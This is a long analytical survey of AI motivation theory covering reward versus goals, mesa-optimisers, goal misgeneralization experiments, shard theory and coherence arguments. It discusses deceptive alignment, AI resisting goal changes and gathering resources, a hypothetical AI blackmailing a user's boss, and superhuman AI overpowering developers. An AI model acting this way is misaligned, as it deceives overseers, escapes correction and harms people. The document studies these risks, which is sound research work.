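Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, uses Donald T. Campbell's idea of a vicarious selector to explain how organisms come to have many values. A vicarious selector is a mechanism that selects among actions in advance, so that natural selection doesn't have to do it by killing the animal. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry. Over billions of years, evolution added pain, thirst, fear, curiosity and attachment, and people added beliefs and social norms. Each selector responds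 to its own part of the situation, and nothing combines them into a single number. A person may forget a diet when hungry and remember it when less hungry, and an animal approaching something may flee when a twig cracks. Heylighen regards this inconsistency as an advantage because the values keep one another from leading to extremes.

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) describes an older engineering counterpart, "swarm relaxation" systems, which consist of many small units linked by weak constraints. The units keep changing state to satisfy as many of the constraints as they can. Motivation in these systems works the same way as thought, so no single statement of a goal decides what the system does. If the cleaning robot worked like this, the low sensor reading would count in favour of the tape. The dirty floor, the owner's likely annoyance and the fact that tape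 is not a cleaning tool would count against it. Other considerations could outweigh any one of these objections, but together the objections would probably keep the robot from using the tape.

Loosemore contrasts swarm relaxation systems with "Canonical Logical AI", which reasons with explicit propositions and maximises expected utility. He noted in 2014 that nobody had built a generally intelligent machine of the logical kind, whereas the world's population of about seven billion humans were all swarm relaxation intelligences. AI has since moved towards swarm relaxation in one respect. A language model's knowledge is spread over billions of weights, and its developers can't find a line in it that states its goal.

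A system without a written goal can still be an optimiser. Suppose each unit changes state only when the change increases the total weight of the satisfied constraints. That total then rises until no single change can raise it further. The system is optimising this total, even though it may have millions of terms that nobody can interpret. It takes far more into account than a paperclip maximiser does, which may well make it safer, depending on what the constraints are.

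### Goals that guide without driving

Ben Goertzel, who works on the open-source AI project OpenCog, used these ideas against Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and against Yudkowsky. In a review essay that shares the book's main title, Goertzel (2015) points to the words "in principle" in Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He notes that the laws of thermodynamics also allow, in principle, a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken devoted to Chairman Mao, and nobody worries about it. He argues that people will build and teach the first advanced AIs, so arguments about minds picked at random from all possible minds reveal little about them. Weinbaum went further in a message to Goertzel, writing that competence and goals "co-evolve and co-determine each other" and that no one can seriously separate them.

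The next objection is that goals explain less than they seem to. Goertzel writes that a person's goals are ideas held in mind, which shift constantly and have limited influence on what the person does. Someone determined enough could fit a utility function to any behaviour, including a person's, but Goertzel compares the result to Ptolemy's epicycles, the extra circles that ancient astronomers used to make their model of the planets fit what they saw.

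This is a good objection to fitted functions that predict nothing new. However, we can predict AlphaZero's play in an unfamiliar position better by assuming it will try to win than by using any list of its habits. No one has found a formula that predicts a person's choice of career nearly as well. Goertzel's comparison therefore applies to some minds and not others, and it doesn't establish which kind an advanced AI would be.

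Goertzel's own project, OpenCog, is an intermediate case. It has formal goals, and he calls it far more goal-driven than any human being, but he says the goals only guide it. Other processes run alongside the goals and can help change them, so the goals that programmers write may do little more than get the system started. He still uses the ability to achieve complex goals as a working definition of intelligence when designing such systems.

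Goertzel expects goals to change mainly because minds develop. A growing child gets better at pursuing old interests and also acquires new ones. He argues that an AI that had to keep maximising its original goal could not develop in this way. It would also lose to rivals that were free to design any successor, because they would have more options than a system whose successors must share its utility function.

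The second half of this argument is weaker than it looks. A system with a fixed final goal can change almost everything else about itself, and it can build a successor that looks nothing like it, as long as the successor serves the goal. Its handicap is the work needed to make sure the successor will do so. This could take a lot of work, since a mind may find it hard to predict what a much cleverer one will do, but Goertzel doesn't estimate how much.

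In a later essay, *Open-Ended Motivations*, Goertzel names two broad aims that would motivate an open-ended mind in place of reward: individuation, which means surviving as a distinct system in uncertain conditions with limited resources, and self-transcendence, which means becoming something fundamentally different. Such a system would use expected-reward maximisation only as a tool for particular occasions. If an action is equally likely to score 10 or −10, an ordinary reward maximiser averages the two and treats it like an action that does nothing. Goertzel would have the system remember both possibilities, learn from each, and perhaps redefine the action or the reward. An observer could often identify afterwards which goals the system had been pursuing, but could not generally predict which ones it would pursue next.

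The first of these aims, surviving with limited resources, reintroduces self-preservation, which Goertzel suspected in 2015 was a human and biological concern that advanced AI might leave behind. A system with this aim would clearly benefit from safety and more resources, both of which are on Omohundro's list.

Goertzel also briefly dismisses the paperclip maximiser. He argues that a system that turned the universe into paperclips would destroy itself, so he would call it a rogue physical process, comparable to an atom bomb, rather than a general intelligence. That may be a reasonable way to use the word "intelligence", but it doesn't affect whether someone could build the machine or whether anyone could stop it.

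### Understanding a goal and caring about it

Loosemore has a more direct argument against such scenarios. In the one that gives his paper its title, people tell a superintelligent machine to make humanity happy, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip against their will. Loosemore thinks this scenario is incoherent. A machine clever enough to be unstoppable would know that its concepts are imprecise, that its probabilities contain errors and that it has to stop its searches early. When its programmers protested, it ought to suspect that its reasoning had gone wrong. To continue anyway, it would have to follow what Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, which contradicts what it knows about itself. He predicts it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself as a swarm relaxation system. In another version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*,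 he is more cautious and expects the redesign to make the machine only "(probably) safer".

Rob Bensinger, of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is known for the short reply that "the genie knows, but doesn't care." It applies the orthogonality thesis to the machine's knowledge of what people want. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* paraphrases Bensinger, Yudkowsky and Soares as holding that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values, not getting it to understand them.

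A machine that maximises expected utility and knows it is fallible will keep revising $p(o \mid a)$, its beliefs about what its actions will lead to. But if its utility function $u$ is a measurement, such as the amount of dopamine in human brains, the programmers' protest tells it something true about the programmers without giving it a reason to change $u$. The programmers made a mistake when they wrote $u$, but the machine has made none as judged by $u$.

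Loosemore's argument is stronger if the goal is a concept that the machine has to interpret. If the machine is trying to promote whatever people mean by "happiness", it can be wrong about what they mean, and a crowd of people objecting to the drip is strong evidence that it is wrong. Whether his argument works therefore depends on how the goal is stored and what it refers to. People now usually give language models instructions in ordinary words, which is closer to giving them a concept to interpret, provided that the model is trying to do what the words mean.

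Loosemore also suggests adding code that checks the machine's plans against what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this and warned that a machine built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asks why it would rewire them before checking, when its instructions were to check first. This is a fair answer, because a rule about what to do before acting differs from a quantity to maximise, and the rewiring would break the rule. But the protection then comes from a rule that somebody chose and managed to build in, not from the machine's high intelligence.

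His prediction that the machine would redesign itself has a similar weakness. A machine evaluates a proposed redesign by its current values, so one that measures success by dopamine levels would reject a design that takes everyone off the drip.

The two sides have been talking about slightly different things for years. In a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, his essay about a genie that grants wishes too literally, Yudkowsky complains that people misread it as predicting that machines would fail to understand human values. He says its point is how much information it takes to specify the goals a machine should have.

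Language models have still changed the practical situation. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* observes that training on human writing gives them ideas of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty very early, but grants that a system can have these ideas without being moved by them. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* proposes making use of such ideas. It accepts Bensinger's argument that a clever machine will not automatically do what people mean, but keeps the useful part of Loosemore's by suggesting that developers could find the machine's own representation of what people mean and make that its goal.

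### The frame problem and the number of chess games

Heylighen goes further than Loosemore and argues that language models cannot separate knowledge from values. They learn by predicting what people write, which contains judgements as well as facts. For a model given the words "Killing innocent people is", "evil" is a likely continuation and "a type of motor sport" is an extremely unlikely one. Heylighen then considers a brilliant model that is asked to design a system to maximise paperclip production and has information about a technique for turning living tissue into paperclips. Heylighen puts the probability that it would suggest using people at zero, because the idea is so remote from anything it learned.

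Behind this is a general argument from the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action matter without examining them all. In chess a player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns. That makes

$$30^{60} \approx 4 \times 10^{88}$$

possible lines of play, more than the number of particles in the universe. An answer of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has $10^{2000}$ possible versions. No computer can score them all, so an intelligent system has to discard nearly everything before it starts calculating. In Heylighen's account, values do the discarding.

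He concludes that an AI with nothing but a utility function would be helpless. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to list hurricanes, termites, sunspots, software bugs and every human being, find a strategy for each, and then check how the strategies interact. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites, but the metal can rust. He therefore considers it astronomically unlikely that a machine pursuing only one goal could take over the world.

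Chess is an odd example, because chess programs face this same explosion and still beat every human player with one fixed goal. AlphaZero searches only a tiny fraction of the possible lines, because its neural network estimates from the position alone who is likely to win and which moves are worth examining. If such estimates cut the moves considered at each turn from 30 to 3, looking six turns ahead would mean examining 729 lines instead of 729 million.

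The estimates in AlphaZero's network do the same job as vicarious selectors. They depend on context, and the program learned them as it learned to play, so in a sense its competence and its values developed together. But they all serve the goal that its programmers fixed, and they could have served the goal of losing just as well. The frame problem shows that a capable agent needs learned filters, but not that those filters must include any concern for people, because they can pick out what is relevant to any goal.

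Heylighen accepts that rules of thumb and more computing power help manage the explosion of possibilities in chess, but he argues that the real world is different because its possibilities are unlimited and reliable data are scarce. The difference is real, since a program can play millions of games against itself to improve its estimates, while nobody can rerun an economy. However, the difficulty is the same for good goals and bad ones. An AI that could handle the real world well enough to run a profitable company could also acquire money and computers for some other purpose. Like the company's competitors, it would deal with obstacles as it met them and would not need a complete list in advance.

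The argument is still useful because it shows that predicting a real system's behaviour requires knowing its learned filters as well as its official goal. If the system learned those filters from human writing, it may never consider some terrible plans. This is the most hopeful idea in Heylighen's paper, and researchers can test it on real models.

He overstates it, though, when he puts the probability at zero. In one of his own examples, a user is about to lose a job, and a well-meaning AI tries to help by looking for incriminating evidence to blackmail the boss with. Heylighen thinks developers can prevent this with guardrails, meaning training that makes a model refuse certain actions. But if a model needs guardrails to stop it from considering blackmail, then its plans can sound plausible and still include harmful steps. Human writing contains plenty of blackmail. Later training may also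 alter the filters, if Byrnes is right about what reinforcement learning favours.

### Whether unpredictable goals make a system safer

Weinbaum and Veitas admit that open-ended intelligence is "inherently unpredictable as to its final products" and therefore hard to use. Goertzel agrees with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that an AI which freely modifies itself will probably abandon its original human-friendly goals, and agrees in part that its new goals will have little to do with human values. He disputes their claim that this would probably kill everyone, because he thinks nobody can estimate the likelihood. The AI might instead ignore people or go somewhere it finds more interesting.

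Goertzel is right that if nobody can estimate the danger, Bostrom and Yudkowsky are not justified in calling it nearly certain. But in that case there is also no basis for confidence that the machine would be safe.

Marklund and colleagues measure how much information a machine's objective carries about what people want. Their theorems suggest that if the machine revises its objective for reasons unconnected with people's wishes, the revision can't add any such information and may destroy some. If people's reactions help to shape the revision, it can add a lot. On this reasoning, unpredictability doesn't help in itself, and it matters what drives the changes.

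The main example of open-ended intelligence in Weinbaum and Veitas's paper is evolution, which has no goal and has produced predators, parasites and mass extinctions along with everything else. Goertzel himself calls it "extremely cruel and wasteful" by human standards, and hopes to keep its openness without its methods. The competition he describes would make that harder. If the future AIs that win are those that build the most powerful successors, the survivors will be good at gaining power whether or not any of them adopted power as a goal.

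Heylighen recognises this danger. Present language models seem safe to him because they have no drive to survive and because developers and users select them for being useful. He makes an exception for AI agents that could copy themselves with variations, because selection would then favour the copies that spread best, and those copies might come to compete with people for electricity. So his reassurance holds only while people control which systems get copied, and that condition does not depend on how many values the systems have.

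A system without a fixed objective could still be safer in two ways. First, it would have less reason to protect its present goals, so people might find it easier to correct. Byrnes expects ordinary reward maximisers to become dangerous when people try to correct them. However, the system would also have less reason to keep good goals when something else pushed against them. Second, its many different values might keep each other from extremes, as Heylighen and Loosemore describe. This is plausible and familiar from human life, but it requires that some of the values oppose a harmful plan and are strong enough to stop it.

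A system without a stable goal would be harder to analyse. Someone who knows that a machine's goal is to win at chess can predict something about how it will play in new positions. If the goal isn't stable, the analyst has to know how the system's values interact and what will change them next, and has to decide whether to study one machine or the whole population of machines and people around it. Weinbaum and Veitas had not simulated this process in 2015 and left that for later research. But they also say that values can settle, and that a system whose values have settled behaves much as the conventional theory describes. Analysing an open-ended system by its objectives would therefore work during its stable periods and fail when the system outgrew the goals the analyst had identified.

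## The view that reward shapes a system without becoming its goal

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that knowing exactly which reward developers used to train a system reveals much less about its goals than people assume. Turner, who did a doctorate on reinforcement learning theory, admits he once believed, as textbooks suggest, that trained agents try to get reward. The essay instead describes reward as something that "chisels cognitive grooves" into a system during training, and treats what the system then pursues as a separate question.

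### One step of training

The smallest useful example is a policy with two actions, A and B. It stores a number for each, $z_A$ and $z_B$, and picks A with probability

$$\pi(A) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}}$$

Both numbers start at 0, so each action has a probability of one half. A earns a reward of 1 and B earns nothing. The training algorithm is REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. It lets the policy act once and then changes the stored numbers by

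$$\Delta z = \alpha \, r \, \nabla_z \log \pi(a)$$

where $a$ is the action taken, $r$ is its reward and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, here 1. The gradient $\nabla_z \log \pi(a)$ is the direction of change that makes the action more probable.

Suppose the policy picks A. The gradient is then $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ for $z_A$ and $-0.5$ for $z_B$, so $z_A$ becomes 0.5 and $z_B$ becomes −0.5. Their difference, the log-odds of A, rises from 0 to 1, and the probability of A rises from 0.5 to $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. Picking A again would raise it to about 0.82. If the policy had picked B first, the reward of 0 would have made the update zero and left the policy unchanged.

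In this calculation, the reward only sets the size of a change. Afterwards the policy still consists of two numbers, neither of which represents reward. If the developer stops training after one step and moves the reward from A to B, the policy will still pick A 73 per cent of the time.

A planner might instead store a prediction that A earns 1 and B earns 0, and pick the action with the higher predicted reward. If someone corrects its predictions after the swap, it picks B without any practice, because it uses expected reward to choose. Until the swap, a well-trained version of the first policy would behave just like the planner.

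### Why Turner doubts that agents will seek reward

Turner tests for reward-seeking by asking whether an agent would choose reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward. A reward-seeking diner, for example, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza over the pizza itself. Turner guesses that most people would choose the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. Turner also expects advanced agents to care about reward to some extent, but denies that it will be their main motive.

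The central argument is that training strengthens the computations active when reward arrives, and these need not be about reward. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The computations active in the robot's network at that moment mostly concern rubbish, bins and its own arm, so the update mostly reinforces those. The robot may later learn what the button does. But it has never acted in order to get the button pressed, so the knowledge alone gives it no reason to seize the button. It even has a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of picking up rubbish.

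Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent is rewarded for filling a bin, and the bin is the only red object in the room, training equally favours getting reward, filling the bin and approaching red things. Some theorems do guarantee that a reinforcement learning algorithm ends with the best possible policy for its reward, but they assume that the value of every reachable reward, however remote, eventually affects the agent's present choices. By that logic, people would travel across the world to take cocaine. The theorems also require the agent to explore every action, and a real agent that tried each one even once would soon destroy itself.

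This establishes that reward-seeking is not automatic, but it is weaker evidence of how likely it is, because a large network has plenty of room to represent reward and a policy made of two numbers has none. In the replies to the essay, Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human judgements, argues that once a system understands its situation, choosing whatever will be rewarded tends to score better than trying to do the task, so training should gradually favour it. The two approaches score equally only if the reward matches the task perfectly, which Christiano calls an extremely strong condition. Another reader, Lukas Finnveden, adds that an AI trained on human feedback can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like.

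Steven Byrnes partly defends Turner, arguing that an agent may come to value the task first and then, if it is clever enough, avoid experiences that would change its values. He would still soften Turner's claim that agents won't seek reward, saying only that they won't necessarily seek it.

Christiano's point is a strong one for language models, because their rewards are usually imperfect proxies. Turner also did not analyse what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model, as it now usually does. The pretraining text includes a lot about rewards, graders and tests, so the model may already have computations about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Researchers have since run experiments to look for these computations.

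### Planners and learned reward models

In a note added in 2023, Turner wrote that the essay covers model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't require a model that predicts what each action will lead to. Critics point to AlphaZero, which plans with such a model. The longer its search runs, the less the errors in its network's estimates matter. Programs of this kind will give up territory in Go to make a narrow win safer, because the reward depends only on winning, not on the margin.

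AlphaZero is a good counterexample to the claim that reward never ranks outcomes for a trained system, but it doesn't illustrate reward-seeking well. Its search works out the result from a simulated board, so the calculation contains no separate reward signal that it could take control of. In Everitt and Hutter's terms, this makes it closer to a utility maximiser than a reward maximiser.

A model-free algorithm can also produce a system that tracks reward. For example, a network with memory could train on many versions of the two-action task, with payoffs that swap at unpredictable times, while receiving its past rewards as input. The best strategy is to switch actions after a few low payoffs. If the network learns this strategy, it will adapt to each new swap with its weights frozen, although its training algorithm only strengthened rewarded behaviour.

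Outside board games, a planner also needs a way to score imagined futures, which come with no reward attached. Writing the scoring rule by hand is hard even for a goal as simple as making paperclips. If the rule counts the paperclips in view, the agent does best by staring at paperclips. If it counts those in the agent's internal picture of the world, the rule can break when that picture changes. Capable planners will therefore probably have to learn a reward model from examples and use it to plan.

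Such an agent maximises its own estimate of value, which may differ from both the designers' wishes and the original reward. Developers could correct the estimate with new examples, but it could also drift with experience, and planning tends to select options that the estimate overrates. Suppose 1,000 plans are all worth 0 and the agent's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking plan will then appear to be worth about 3.2, compared with about 1.5 if there are only 10 plans, so a more thorough search increases the overestimate. The agent will be merely erratic if its errors are scattered, but it will have a wrong goal if they are all in the same direction.

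### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines the gap between a training objective and a learned goal. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the only search was done by its designer. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for good weights. The network it produces may do no searching, like the bottle cap, or it may run a search of its own, in which case the paper calls it a mesa-optimiser (a learned optimiser).

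Developers choose the objective of the training algorithm, but the objective of a learned optimiser is whatever happened to perform well in training. Hubinger and colleagues therefore divide alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means matching the training objective to what the designers want, and inner alignment means matching the learned objective to the training objective. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red may learn to seek doors or to seek red things. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to seek red things would skilfully navigate to those objects instead of the doors.

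"Risks from Learned Optimization" also describes a worse possibility, deceptive alignment, in which a learned optimiser has learned what the training objective is but scores well on it only as a means to some other end. Its behaviour during training could look the same as an aligned system's.

Van Merwijk told Turner that the essay's main idea was already in this paper. Turner objected to calling the reward an objective at all, even the training algorithm's objective. A more practical disagreement is about what forms inside a network. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, though they acknowledge that this needs more work. Turner expects many separate habits and motives, at least in the early and middle stages of training.

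### The coin at the end of the level

The red-door example was hypothetical, but Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced the first real examples in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10, for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The levels varied in other ways, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

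The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward function had been correct throughout, but in training the agent could earn the reward either by pursuing the coin or by going right, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

The training method used an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which predicts future reward and helps to train the actor. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from the game. It predicted much more reward near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent pass through the final wall. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there, but the agent went through the wall all 114 times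 it got that far. The same reward, in a single training run, had trained the critic to assign high value to the wall and the actor to move right.

An observer can fit a goal to anything, so calling this a goal requires some care. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing two explanations of an agent's path, one in which the agent was pursuing some reward function and one in which it was following a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid world, this method gave a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed to an agent that skilfully went to the old location of its target, and about 7 per cent to an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger worlds, so they could not apply it to CoinRun.

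Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) later repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of each level could find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a more systematic remedy, which concentrates training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. It also checks that failing agents had kept their skills and were pursuing a proxy, although training had never used the proxy as a reward.

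### Predicting goals from training history

The gap between reward and goal would matter much less if developers could predict which goal a training run will produce, but intuition is not a reliable guide. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape usually mattered more in their mazes.

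Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black diamond. Most agents trained in two stages, with a different target in each. The researchers then placed every agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Features that had earned reward in the first stage still attracted the agents somewhat after the second, even if the second target lacked them. If the two targets shared a feature, that feature became more attractive, and the agent learned less about the second target's new features.

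The results were complicated, but a model predicted the agents' preferences from their training history. It used the same 57 fitted parameters for all the agents in an enlarged set of 298, while each agent's network had 4.8 million weights. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to choose a system's goals through its training. But the experiments used small mazes, and the researchers already knew to measure shape and colour. Nobody has a comparable list of features to measure for a language model's values.

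Training can also select a whole bundle of behaviour by testing only part of it. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small language model to answer as one of two characters, Alice or Bob, with about equal probability. Alice correctly answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused the same questions when they were labelled B, while Bob did the opposite.

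They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, with a reward for correct answers. The names played no part in the reward, but the model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40 to 63 per cent, and on those labelled B it fell from 40 per cent to zero. The mathematics resembles the two-action example. If character $i$ has weight $w_i = e^{\eta_i}/\sum_j e^{\eta_j}$ and earns an average reward $r_i$ in training, then following the gradient changes $\eta_i$ at the rate

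$$\dot{\eta}_i = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_j w_j r_j$$

Nothing in this equation refers to what the character does outside training. The experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues shows that more training on a reward can make behaviour elsewhere worse, with no loss of the underlying ability. They built the two characters deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often such bundles form by themselves.

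### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Turner developed these ideas into an account of how people come to have values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Berkeley research centre where Turner then worked, describes values as "shards", influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. When a friend smiles, for example, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or to tell a joke. Over time this builds a friendship shard, which becomes active when friends are around or in mind.

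Each active shard makes some plans more likely to be chosen and others less likely. Someone deciding how to spend the evening may be drawn to a friend's party, a warm bed and an unfinished report, and the choice depends on the strength of all three. In this account, shards are mostly about things in the world. A reward in the brain helped to create the friendship shard, but the shard promotes plans that are good for the friend. This is supposed to explain why people who know about the brain's reward system rarely want to have it stimulated directly.

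In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope discussed whether superhuman AI would ruthlessly optimise one objective or have a mixture of desires that depend on context. There is little direct evidence for shards in neural networks. Brown and Young's agents, which kept old attractions alongside new ones, fit the idea of shards fairly well. However, in about 90 per cent of new pairings, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often. An agent can therefore have several learned values and still trade them off quite consistently.

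Shard theory resembles Heylighen's account of many values that restrain one another, but it gives developers a larger role. They choose the rewards and the situations in which the system receives them, and these choices determine which shards grow. Turner concludes that researchers should stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximise and instead ask which pattern of reinforcement produces good motives.

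### Two opposite forecasts from one premise

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that a trained system does not simply acquire the goal it was trained for, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. Engineers understand the algorithm that adjusts the weights, but not how billions of weights produce a particular action, and they cannot write a goal directly into the system. Instead, the system acquires preferences that happened to accompany success in training. Given greater abilities and new options, it will satisfy those preferences in ways nobody intended, much as people whose ancestors needed sugar for energy now buy sweeteners that provide none. They expect a superhuman AI to remake the world to suit its preferences, and think the result is unlikely to include living people.

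A forum post, *We cannot directly choose an AGI's utility function*, makes a narrower case about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It argues that developers cannot choose the ideal utility function they debate, because no programming language has an instruction for carrying out whatever plan will lead to a cure for cancer. One reader replied that developers could make that choice if they understood a system's internal model of the world well enough to find the variables for the things they care about. On this view, present methods prevent developers from choosing a system's goals, but better tools for reading networks might make it possible.

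The optimists and the pessimists also compare AI training with different human examples. Shard theorists look at a single lifetime, in which fairly crude rewards usually produce someone who cares about friends and family. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which selected for surviving offspring and produced people who use contraception. Developers have more control than evolution had, because they can choose each training episode as well as the innate drives. But no one designed the human reward system to produce kindness, and developers can't work out how to copy it just from knowing that it succeeds. If Byrnes is right that it relies on special detectors for other people, ordinary rewards for good behaviour may leave out the essential part.

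They disagree, too, about how much an imperfect result matters. Suppose an AI divides a fixed stock of resources between something strange, with a weight of 0.9, and human welfare, with a weight of 0.1. If each drive has logarithmic returns, so that every doubling of its share is worth the same, the AI maximises

$$0.9 \ln x + 0.1 \ln(1 - x)$$

The best $x$ is 0.9, which leaves a tenth of everything for people. If returns are constant instead of diminishing, the system maximises $0.9x + 0.1(1 - x)$ and people get nothing. Shard theorists tend to imagine a mind with diminishing returns, and Yudkowsky and Soares one with constant returns. Even with diminishing returns, the mind is safe only if its drive concerns human welfare as people understand it, and not something that only correlated with welfare during training.

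The mixture of drives may also change as the system becomes more capable. Shard theorists themselves expect that drives that can plan ahead will gain influence over those that only react. *We cannot directly choose an AGI's utility function* predicts that an AGI will begin with conflicting desires and gradually settle into a consistent utility function as it modifies itself. A weak concern for people might survive that process as part of a compromise, or a stronger drive might remove it.

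The coin experiments offer some support to both sides. Changing 2 per cent of the levels corrected the agent's goal in most cases, which suggests that training can install the right goal without covering every situation. But the researchers knew the right goal, knew to vary the coin's position, and could watch the agent fail as often as they liked. For an advanced AI, an important untested situation might be one in which it could overpower its developers, who cannot safely include that situation in its training.

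## Whether rationality requires a capable system to have a utility function

People who expect an AI's conflicting desires to settle into one consistent utility function usually rely on an older argument about rational choice. They argue that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes needlessly give up things it wants, and that a capable agent will learn not to. Part of this argument is a theorem, but the rest depends on what the agent wants, how developers train it and how much it loses by being inconsistent.

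### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns choices between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with a probability of 1. There are four axioms:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
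- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30 per cent chance of X to a 30 per cent chance of Y, provided that the other 70 per cent leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other probability above zero.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than having Y for certain, and some other gamble between them is worse.

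An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent likes lottery $L$ at least as much as lottery $M$ exactly when

$$\sum_o L(o)\,u(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o M(o)\,u(o)$$

where $L(o)$ is the probability that $L$ gives to outcome $o$.

The utilities come from the agent's choices. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a clean kitchen and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, the clean kitchen has a utility of 0.7. Continuity guarantees that there is such a gamble for every outcome, and independence lets the agent replace the outcome with its gamble inside any larger lottery. Every lottery therefore reduces to an overall chance of getting the best outcome instead of the worst, and the agent prefers whichever lottery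 has the larger chance.

The theorem doesn't imply that an agent should satisfy the axioms, or that it loses anything by violating them. Those claims need separate arguments, which are mostly money-pump arguments.

### Money pumps and the inference to capable AI

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay a cent for the swap. Starting with A, it pays a cent to exchange A for C, another to exchange C for B, and a third to exchange B for A. It now has A again but is three cents poorer, and a thousand rounds would cost it 30 dollars. No utility function over A, B and C fits its preferences, because it would have to satisfy $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$.

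In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy does strictly better. Here the agent could have kept A and its money.

In one of his examples, which involves no swindler, a hospital administrator with a fixed budget wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If the administrator pays for the transplant when he could have bought ten such machines, he saves one life with money that would have saved thirty. To avoid all such waste, he has to make decisions that fit a single price per life (apart from options that cost more than what is left of the budget), even if he would never knowingly put a price on a life.

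A similar argument applies to beliefs. Someone who thinks a coin has a 60 per cent chance of heads and a 70 per cent chance of tails should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, and 70 cents for one that pays a dollar on tails. The two tickets together cost $1.30 and always pay one dollar.

Yudkowsky generalises from such cases to advanced AI. He concedes that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, so even a very capable machine will waste something. But people are unlikely to spot a mistake that a much cleverer machine has missed, so the machine will look to them as if it has consistent preferences. Omohundro had used the same kind of reasoning earlier. Combined with instrumental convergence, this reasoning implies that a capable AI will behave like an expected-utility maximiser, gather resources and resist changes to its goals.

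Yudkowsky points out that the hospital example assumes the administrator wants to save lives. The argument shows how someone who wants this must behave, but it can't show that anyone does want it.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), shows how to construct a utility function that fits any agent at all. The agent's policy determines which action $a$ it takes after each history $h$. Define

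$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

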